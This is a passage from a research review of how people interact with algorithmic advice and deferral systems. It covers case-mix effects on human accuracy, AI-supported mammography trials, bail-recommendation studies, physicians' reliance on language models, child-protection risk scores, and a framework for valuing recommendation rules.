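The mix of cases can matter even when every case carries the same notice. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first checked which cases standard methods defer to people. A model trained on few examples of a class tends to make less certain predictions about that class, so it defers those cases more often. In one set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training scans showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Three deferral methods, each set to defer 10% of all scans, deferred between 38% and 48% of the scans with a pneumothorax.

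For a naturally rare condition, this makes the doctor's queue less lopsided. If pneumothorax were as rare in the test scans as in training, it would appear in roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred scans instead of 3%. A lopsided queue is more likely when a class is scarce in the training data but common in use, as might happen if a hospital bought a model trained where a disease is rare. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing most examples of one class from a training set of galaxy photographs. That class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third.

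The researchers then tested how such a queue affects people. They recruited 226 participants online, and each classified 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. All read that an AI model had judged it better to involve a person for these images. Participants did not learn the mix or receive feedback, and the researchers offered a bonus for high accuracy. The two approximate figures below are derived from the other results.

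| Images in the queue | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth, half non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class made up most of their queue. The odds of a correct answer on a smooth galaxy were 2.2 times as high in the balanced group as in the mostly smooth group. For non-smooth galaxies, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the balanced group as in the mostly non-smooth group. In the clinic example, a 10-point drop like the one on smooth galaxies would be just enough to end complementarity.

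Psychologists have described two effects that could apply here, and they would lead to opposite results. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that seldom appear, which would lead to more errors on the rare class. Researchers have found it among airport screeners and in mammography. The test-taker's effect is named after students who see that the last five answers were all "B" and start to doubt a sixth. People expect a mixture of answers and adjust their own to produce one, which leads to errors on the common class. The galaxy results fit the test-taker's effect.

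The size of the shift also fits this explanation. People in the mostly smooth group called only about 57% of the images smooth, although 90% were. They would have called 67% smooth if they had matched the balanced group's accuracy on each class. They don't seem to have become worse at telling the galaxies apart, since accuracy averaged equally across the two classes was 75%, 74% and 72% in the three groups. They became more willing to give the rare answer. This raised their accuracy on the rare class but lowered it on the common class, which made up 90% of their images.

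Pesenti and colleagues also found that when people in the lopsided groups changed their answer after a run of identical ones, they were more likely to be wrong the longer the run had been. Run length had no such effect in the balanced group. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people grow uneasy about long runs, because the pattern could appear even if nobody remembered their previous answers. In the mostly smooth group, about 98% of "smooth" answers were right, but only about 20% of "non-smooth" answers were. Long runs there would usually be runs of "smooth", so the answer that ended one would usually be "non-smooth" and therefore probably wrong.

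It's hard to say which effect would be stronger in a hospital. The galaxy sorters were amateurs who got no feedback, while a radiologist hears biopsy results and learns roughly how often disease occurs, so she may be more likely to miss rare findings than to doubt a long run of the same one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would be easy to try. Under either effect, her accuracy on a given scan depends on which other scans the software sends her.

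### Changes over a working day

Accuracy can also drift while the mix of cases stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a morning decline in radiologists' specificity that amounts to 11 more false alarms for every 100 healthy patients. The figure comes from a workshop, so the decline in a working clinic may differ, but a drop that large would be enough to reverse many deferral decisions.

Their history-aware rule produced modest gains on ordinary images. With simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators, the system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than with a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' recorded answers in the original order, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person. The replay includes real lapses and difficulty with particular images, but the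 annotators had worked without a deferral system.

Mou and colleagues measured how often the system ranked a chest X-ray with a given finding above one without it. The rule raised this rate from 79.2% to 83.6% in one simulated setting and from 77.4% to 80.6% in another. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

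On the ordinary images, nearly all of the gain came from learning how an expert's performance usually changes over a session. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Where staff tire on a predictable schedule, a rule based on the clock might therefore do almost as well. Feedback was more useful when an expert departed from her usual pattern. Even then, a system that stops deferring to a tired radiologist gets no more answers from her, so it can't detect her recovery unless it occasionally sends her a case.

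### Breast screening with AI routing

The strongest evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans with a risk score of 1 to 9 and two read scans with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's account of the trial.

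The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a screening that missed them and the next one due. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This showed that screening with AI was no worse, within the trial's margin, but not that it was better. A position paper by an expert panel, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, adds that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and did 44% less reading with AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

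Because the trial randomised women to one whole procedure or the other, its results include any change in how radiologists read the scans. A health service needs this comparison of whole procedures, but it doesn't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks, and a designer can't learn from it whether radiologists became better or worse at reading a particular kind of scan.

A German study called PRAIM also observed radiologists at work, but without randomisation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, who could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal and flagged the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the viewer judged a flagged scan clear, an alert prompted her to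 look again. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled women for further tests at about the same rate.

Some of the radiologists read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features they wanted for difficult scans. The AI group therefore contained more easy scans, and Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with one that corrected for this. Radiologists using the AI viewer also spent less time on scans tagged normal, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others. Some of that difference is sensible because those scans are easier, but the tag may also have led radiologists to look less carefully. They still found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal.

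At least one radiologist read every scan in both studies, so neither tested a system that decides cases alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of such a system by changing the recorded result of every scan tagged normal to "normal". In this calculation, the AI group's detection rate stayed 16.7% above the control group's, recalls were 15% lower, and radiologists had 56.7% fewer scans to read.

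These figures recombine old readings, so they hold only if radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as before. But screening found cancer in about 14 per 1,000 of those scans, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall. If radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is more common, detection might be better than estimated, but they might also recall more healthy women. An earlier retrospective analysis by Leibig and colleagues, which found that this kind of referral performed better than either the AI or radiologists alone, relies on the same assumption.

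### Testing a deferral rule

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats deferral like a medical treatment and estimates its effect on the cases that receive it. This is simplest when the model's answers to the deferred cases are also on record, because the analyst can then compare the person with the model on the same cases. In the clinic, deferral adds 20 points on the type 3 cases but only 6.7 points overall, because these cases are a third of the total.

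The comparison can also show who benefits. In a chest X-ray test with the system set to defer about 20% of scans, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred scans by 26 points for male patients. The gain for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance.

When the model's answers to deferred cases are missing, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design. If a system defers every case above some score, two nearly identical cases can fall on either side of the threshold, and only the one above it goes to a person. A jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of handing such cases to a person. The design gives little information about cases far from the threshold, and it needs a lot of data. Most estimates on real datasets were not statistically significant.

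Both methods assume that the result in one case does not depend on which other cases the system defers, but the galaxy experiment gives a reason to doubt this. An analyst can still use the first method to learn whether deferral helps under the current rule. But if the clinic moves the threshold, the doctor's queue changes, and her accuracy may change even on the cases she was already receiving. Palomba and colleagues leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

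A clinic can study this by randomising, but what it learns depends on what it randomises. If it sends the doctor a random 2% of the cases that the rule would normally keep, it will learn how accurate she is on types 1 and 2 while her queue stays almost the same. It won't learn how the queue affects her, because that effect comes from all of the cases together.

To measure that, the clinic has to randomise whole days, giving her only type 3 cases on some days and the ordinary mix on others, and then compare her accuracy on type 3 cases alone. It needs about 200 type 3 cases under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, and more if her accuracy varies from day to day. Only a third of the ordinary mix is type 3, so she would have to see about 600 cases on the ordinary days. The clinic could also tell her on a random half of the days that the model had chosen her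 cases, which would separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of the mix.

A screening programme that already uses two independent readers could run a better test at less risk to patients. For each scan, the programme could randomly choose which reader sees it in a queue sorted by AI and which sees it among ordinary scans. Every scan would then be read under both arrangements, and every patient would still have two readers.

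## Measuring how people respond to recommendations

When an algorithm advises on every case, its designer needs to know how much each recommendation changes the decision, which is called responsiveness, κ(x). The designer can't calculate it from ordinary case files, because each defendant appears in them with only one recommendation. The files do show how often judges override the algorithm, but that rate doesn't measure responsiveness.

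### Why override rates mislead

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. The 82% agreement rate does not show that the recommendations strongly influenced the judges, because they would often have agreed with the algorithm without seeing its recommendations. The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants, and the judges released 83%. If the judges had released 83% of defendants at random, they would have agreed with the algorithm about 72% of the time. Judges also see much of the same criminal history that the algorithm uses, so even without recommendations they would probably agree more often than that.

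A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured this coincidence directly. A judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases, and the researchers calculated it for the other half as well. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

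A high override rate can mislead in the other direction. In 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending that judges not require money bail, a payment to leave jail, from defendants with a low or moderate risk level. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the law raised the share of these defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%, so judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of these cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Someone comparing only override rates would conclude that one group of judges followed the advice and the other ignored it, although the two responses were about the same size.

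### Three ways to measure the response

One option is to randomise whether people see the advice, as in Dane County. A fixed formula still decides what the advice is, so this compares one recommendation with none. Responsiveness is the sum of two such comparisons:

κ(x) = [P(D = 1 | R = 1, x) − P(A = 1 | x)] + [P(A = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | R = 0, x)].

Here A is the active decision, which the judge makes without a recommendation. The experiment reveals the first bracket where the formula recommends release and the second where it recommends against release, but never both for the same x. Learning both would require overlap, meaning that similar cases have received different recommendations.

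The Dane County counts show what this leaves out. Here D is 1 if the judge releases someone on a signed promise to return and 0 if the judge requires cash bail. Among defendants whom the formula recommended releasing, the judge released 85.1% without seeing the advice and 88.6% after seeing it. Among those for whom it recommended cash bail, the judge released 56.7% without the advice and 48.4% with it. The two brackets are therefore about 3.5 and 8.3 points, each from a different group of defendants. Adding them gives a κ of about 0.12, which is correct only if each recommendation would change the judge's release rate by the same amount in both groups. The trial did not measure how the judge would respond to the opposite advice for either group, and a designer who wants to reverse the advice for some defendants needs to know that.

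Randomising the recommendation gives κ(x) directly. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, whose κ is 0.4, sees 200 similar defendants, and a random half come with a recommendation to release and the rest with a recommendation to detain. She releases 40 more defendants in the "release" group than in the "detain" group. In the "release" group, 14 defendants miss court or commit an offence before trial, compared with 6 in the "detain" group. If the advice affects outcomes only through her decisions, the 8 extra incidents come from the 40 extra releases, so defendants whose release depends on the advice have a 20% chance of misconduct if released. This figure applies only to cases where the advice changes her decision, so it may differ from the average for everyone with features x. It also assumes that she never releases a defendant because the algorithm advised detention, or detains one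 because it advised release.

Zhou calls this an encouragement design and notes that it is common where nobody can force people to act, as with reminders to renew food benefits. A court would find it harder to justify, because judges would get advice about some defendants that contradicts the formula. It might accept random advice in close cases, but it would then learn κ only for those cases. Judges who know that some of the advice is random may also, sensibly, pay less attention to all of it. Researchers avoid the ethical problem by giving deliberately wrong advice in tests on old or invented cases, where nobody's treatment depends on the answer.

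The third approach, regression discontinuity, uses past records instead of an experiment. If a formula recommends detention above a threshold score, the jump in decisions there equals κ for defendants near the threshold, as long as nothing else changes at that point. The 14-point fall in the mid-Atlantic city suggests a κ of about 0.14, but the risk score that judges saw also rose from 5 to 6 at the threshold, so they may have been responding partly to the score.

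Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level in Kentucky, where judges heard defendants' risk levels even before the law introduced recommendations. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off for "high" risk were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, when only the risk level changed at the cut-off, the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, about half of the later gap. The subtraction also removes the effect of prior felony convictions, which were more common just above the cut-off in both periods.

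Even 6.2 points may be slightly too high, because the law also made judges consider risk levels, which Albright estimates they had been using in only about 80% of cases. The pre-law figure is also noisy because it comes from less than three months of data. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so the comparison again covers only one bracket of κ.

All three designs can in principle measure effects on outcomes as well as decisions, but measuring effects on outcomes takes many more cases. If κ is 0.14 and the defendants whose release depends on the advice have a 20% chance of misconduct, the misconduct rate would change by less than 3 percentage points. Detecting that change reliably would take roughly 2,700 cases under each recommendation.

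### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody learns what detained defendants would have done, so bail records alone can't show how accurate a judge is. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can still measure whether advice reduces errors, even though it cannot measure the error rate with or without advice. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or requires cash bail from someone who would not have offended if released. Randomisation makes the groups with and without advice alike, so each should contain the same share of defendants who would not offend if released. If the judge correctly releases a larger share of defendants in one group, the share wrongly required to pay bail must be smaller by the same amount. Researchers can therefore calculate the change in wrongful bail even though they cannot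 tell which defendants were wrongly required to pay it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports counts from the trial's preliminary data, given here per 1,000 defendants.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, new offence | 224 | 213 |
| Released on a signature, no new offence | 524 | 531 |

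With the advice, the judge made about 11 fewer mistaken releases. Correct releases rose by about 7, so mistaken bail orders must have fallen by about 7. Together, these changes amount to a little under 2 fewer errors per 100 defendants. A simple comparison of these counts has a margin of error of about 7 per 100, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Judging the algorithm on its own is harder, because nobody in the trial received its decisions directly. If the algorithm would have released someone without bail but the judge required it, we can't observe what that person would have done without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results that these missing outcomes could produce. The range is narrow when the judge and the algorithm mostly agree, and sometimes even the best possible result is bad enough to reject the algorithm.

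Angelova and colleagues use differences between judges instead. The court they study assigns judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending this trend suggests a judge who released everyone would see misconduct in 16%. Repeating this at each risk score gives an estimate of how the algorithm would have done by itself.

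The estimate depends heavily on extending the line correctly. If Angelova and colleagues instead filled in the missing outcomes with only the best and worst possibilities, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It is reassuring that they get similar results with several ways of extending the line, including one that goes only as far as the most lenient judge.

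### Judges

The tool in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new offence and committing a new violent offence. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge a printout if the case number ended in an even digit, which made the assignment effectively random. The analysis covers each person's first case in the trial, for 1,891 people in total.

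Imai and colleagues found that the tool's advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge required cash bail from about 25% of defendants both with and without the advice. The overall rate doesn't show that the judge became somewhat stricter after harsh recommendations and somewhat more lenient after mild ones. The researchers also found tentative signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high risk scores.

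Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also found that following the formula automatically would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail and, when they judged decisions by new violent offences, significantly more errors overall. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though that 2024 result is weak evidence about today's models. The judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes learned about the defendant's job and family, none of which the formula used. The judge's low responsiveness to the formula may have been a good thing in this court.

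Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that these interim results cover a single judge. A judge who sees the scores in half of all cases may learn to guess them in the rest, which would shrink the measured effect. The sample of 1,891 cases is also too small to estimate κ(x) for particular kinds of defendant. In a group with a tenth of the cases, the standard error on agreement would rise from 2.0 points to more than 6, exceeding the overall effect.

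Angelova and colleagues had far more data, with 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. They asked whether overrides make decisions more accurate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm will override it often and see less misconduct, even if she is no better at spotting risk. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not have used override rates to tell which judges to trust.

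The better and worse judges seem to differ in how they use private information, U. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would prevent many bad overrides but also the good ones.

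Unsurprisingly, the algorithm did better here than in Dane County. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had less chance to learn anything the algorithm lacked. The two studies also used different tools and definitions of an error, so their results don't contradict each other.

The comparison also depends on what judges are supposed to achieve. In this city, the law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding on release. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims. A judge who gives a young offender a lighter sentence than the algorithm suggests may have a good reason that does not appear in reoffending data.

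Albright used about 131,000 Kentucky cases to study why judges respond to recommendations. Judges became more lenient across the whole range of low and moderate scores. Leniency rose by about 15 points even for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges learned nothing new from a "low" label in those cases. If recommendations mattered only because they conveyed information, they should have had little effect on judges who already knew the risk levels.

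Albright argues that a recommendation partly shields judges from blame, because if someone they release commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever wrote the rule. This fits the results, but judges may also have been deferring to the legislature's wishes, and the two explanations are hard to separate with the data. Under either one, judges would not necessarily respond more to a more accurate algorithm. Albright also cites earlier research, including Stevenson and Doleac's, suggesting that people respond differently to algorithms depending on a defendant's age or socioeconomic status.

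### Doctors

Medical studies can avoid selective labels by using cases with known answers. Researchers can then measure how often people ignore good advice separately from how often they follow bad advice, since the two failures cancel out in an average.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The cases that matter for responsiveness are those where either the physician's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both.

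| | Physician wrong, model right | Physician right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 171 | 48 |
| Physician's final answer was right | 110 (64%) | 31 (65%) |
| Error that remained or was introduced | 61 ignored good advice | 17 followed bad advice |

The physicians could partly tell good advice from bad, since they adopted 64% of the correct answers and only 35% of the wrong ones. Ignoring good advice still led to more wrong answers than following bad advice, because the model was right in most disagreements. The study's counts imply that the model alone got 87.5% of the questions right, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. Choosing perfectly between their own answer and the model's would have given them 94%.

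Sources made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When physicians thought that at least one source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice in 77% of cases, against 34% otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated the sources, so someone who already found an answer plausible may have been more likely both to see support for it and to adopt it. The study also had no group that took a second look without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking twice.

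Randomised trials have compared doctors with and without access to a language model. In the earliest, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and access to GPT-4 made little difference. Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

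The trial randomised access and left physicians to decide what to ask. A physician may have read a correct diagnosis and rejected it, or never asked the question that would have produced it. These problems need different solutions, but comparing the two groups' scores doesn't show which one occurred.

Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial, also by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial found that physicians working with the AI did reliably better than the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from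 written cases or structured tasks. Doctors may respond differently with a patient in the room.

Researchers can measure how readily doctors follow bad advice by deliberately giving them some. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

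| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, the falls in each row measure responsiveness almost directly. They correspond to a κ of about 0.60 for the least experienced group and 0.37 for the most experienced, several times the figures for judges. But the radiologists had been given strong reasons to trust the product, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. *AI Consilium* also describes a separate experiment with written cases, in which Jabbour and colleagues found that deliberately biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's prediction did not solve the problem.

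Radiologists can also fail to benefit from accurate predictions. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not help radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the case. An average effect of zero could mean that they ignored the predictions, or that the benefit of following good predictions offset the harm of following bad ones.

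In real clinics, the response can be hard to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot as part of a referral to a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell from physicians' notes which patients had used it, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that κ was zero, because the chatbot could have changed a few decisions without leaving a pattern in the notes.

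### Child protection workers

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Workers didn't have to use the score, but their notes show that they used it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

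Selective labels are less of a problem here because hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

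The workers changed which children they investigated among those with similar scores, but they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. A designer who measured only how the chance of an investigation changed with the score would have found almost no response and might have scrapped the tool. Suppose 100 children have a score of 18 and workers investigate 30 of them with or without the tool. If the tool leads workers to drop ten children whose family situation is stable and add ten in families where something has just gone wrong, children are safer even though κ is zero.

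The score could do this because it summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, which the workers could see. Their discussion notes suggest that having the history in one number left them more time for the details of the current report. The same score made some investigations more likely and others less likely, which breaks the model's assumption that nobody moves against the advice. This is a reason to be careful about treating a risk score as a recommendation.

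The result needs replication because Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they combined them. The tool also appeared to reduce unequal treatment. Low-scoring Black children were much less likely to face an investigation when workers could see the score, but the sample included only about 170 Black children. The estimated reductions in health gaps between groups were not statistically significant, and an earlier draft had reported a highly significant joint result because of a software error.

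Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would be a case of complementarity. They had to calculate the algorithm's performance because legal and practical barriers ruled out testing automatic decisions.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied what workers do when a risk score is wrong. Staff used a tool to help decide which calls to a child-abuse hotline to pursue, and a technical fault made it display scores that misestimated the risk for some calls. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments overall after it was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong.

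The fault gave real workers bad advice about real families, which an ethics board would probably not allow in a planned experiment. The workers caught some of the errors, while the radiologists who saw planted errors did much worse. A likely reason is that hotline staff can check the score against the caller's account, whereas a suggested mammogram rating comes from the same image that the radiologist is already struggling to interpret. Hotline staff had no warning that the scores might be faulty, so the result reflects ordinary working habits better than a test would.

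### The overall record

Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did worse with the model than the model did alone, as did those in the first GPT-4 trial. This fits the average result of the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that McLaughlin and Spiess cite. But the meta-analysis compares final performance, so it can't show whether people ignored good advice or followed bad advice. It also covers older systems. Grimon and Mills argue that their result is consistent with the meta-analysis because the workers they studied had information that the algorithm lacked and understood what went into the score.

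In a newer review, which *AI Consilium* cites, Wang and colleagues found that clinicians assisted by language models did better on several diagnostic measures than clinicians alone. The benefit varied widely, and they warned of bias in the studies and in which results get published. The two reviews are compatible, since a clinician can improve with a model's help and still do worse than the model alone.

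The estimates of responsiveness also vary widely, partly because the studies compare different things.

| Setting | Comparison | Response | Did following the advice help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | Advice shown or hidden | 5.6 points more agreement | No clear gain; the formula alone was too harsh |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Either side of a threshold | Release fell by 14 points | Usually; 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
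| Bail, Kentucky (Albright) | Threshold, before and after a law | At most about 6 points near the cut-off | Not measured |
| Mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Right or planted wrong suggestion | 37 to 60 points, less with experience | Only when the suggestion was right |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Before and after seeing an answer | Adopted 64% of correct advice and 35% of wrong advice | Yes, on average |
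| Child protection, Colorado (Grimon and Mills) | Score shown or hidden | No rise in investigations of high-scoring children | Harm fell without workers simply following the score |
| Child-abuse hotline (Fogliato and colleagues) | Correct or faulty score | Less adherence to faulty scores | Staff caught some of the errors |

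## Choosing what to recommend

Responsiveness, κ(x), measures how many decisions a recommendation changes. A designer also needs to know whether those changes improve the decisions, because the most accurate prediction can be the wrong thing to recommend.

Of 100 applicants like those in the earlier hiring example, 70 are good workers, worth 1 each, and every hire costs 0.6. Hiring them all would gain 70 − 60 = 10, so τ(x) is 0.1 and the automation benchmark is to hire. The manager, however, has interviewed these applicants. With no recommendation, she hires 60, of whom 54 are good, and rejects 40, of whom 16 are good. If the algorithm makes a recommendation, she follows it for a random half of the applicants.

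| | Hired | Good workers hired | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides and hires everyone | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Algorithm recommends hiring everyone | 80 | 62 | 14 |
| No recommendation | 60 | 54 | 18 |
| Algorithm recommends rejecting everyone | 30 | 27 | 9 |

The prediction is correct, since these applicants are worth hiring on average. But a recommendation to hire makes a difference only for applicants the manager would otherwise reject, and she is right to reject most of them. The advice adds 20 hires, of whom 8 are good and 12 are bad, so the firm loses 4.

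### Four ways to respond

McLaughlin and Spiess describe each case by three potential decisions: what the person would do if advised against the action, if given no recommendation, and if advised to take it. These decisions can form eight patterns, which they sort into four response types.

| Response type | Advised to reject | No recommendation | Advised to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Reject | Reject | Reject |
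| Ignore | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Comply | Reject | Reject | Hire |
| Comply | Reject | Hire | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Reject | Reject |
| Defy | Hire | Hire | Reject |
| Change | Hire | Reject | Hire |
| Change | Reject | Hire | Reject |

Monotonicity is the assumption that defying and changing never occur. It leaves the first four rows, where advice can move a decision towards the recommended action but never away from it. The active decision, A, and whether the person complies are then enough to describe any case.

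The assumption fits a common way of using such tools, in which hiring managers treat a favourable recommendation as a minimum requirement and then apply their own judgement. Managers who would have hired the applicant unaided count as complying, and those who would not have count as ignoring the advice.

These potential decisions depend on the rule that generates the recommendations. A recommendation to hire probably influences people less if the algorithm recommends almost everyone, so a response measured under one rule may not hold when a designer switches to another.

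### What a rule is worth

McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a rule into two parts. The triage effect is the average outcome if people followed every recommendation and decided the remaining cases as they did before the system existed. The response effect is the difference between that average and the actual one. When the algorithm recommends hiring all 100 applicants, the triage effect is a gain of 10. The manager rejects 20 of them, which saves 12 on hiring costs but loses 8 good workers, so the response effect is 4 and the total is 14.

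The response effect also covers cases with no recommendation, if the active decision differs from the old unaided one. It is harder to estimate than the triage effect, because old records can't show how people will react to a rule that nobody has tried. The triage effect can be estimated from old records if they show what either decision would have led to. Designers who maximise only the triage effect assume that people always comply and that the system doesn't change their decisions when it makes no recommendation. If people always comply and the algorithm must always make a recommendation, the best rule is the automation benchmark.

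The value of a rule can also be calculated from the decisions that it changes:

value = value of the active decisions
+ treatment effects in cases where advice to act turns a "no" into a "yes"
− treatment effects in cases where advice not to act turns a "yes" into a "no".

Among the applicants whom the manager hires only because of the advice, 40% are good, so the average treatment effect is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Among those she rejects only because of the advice, 90% are good, so the average effect is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The value of recommending "hire" is 18 − 20 × 0.2 = 14, and the value of recommending "reject" is 18 − 30 × 0.3 = 9. Neither calculation uses the average effect for all applicants, τ(x) = 0.1.

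A trial therefore also needs a group that gets no recommendation. If the firm only compared "hire" and "reject" recommendations, assigned at random to these applicants, it would find that "hire" does better, by 14 to 9, but not that both are worse than giving no recommendation.

### A hiring experiment

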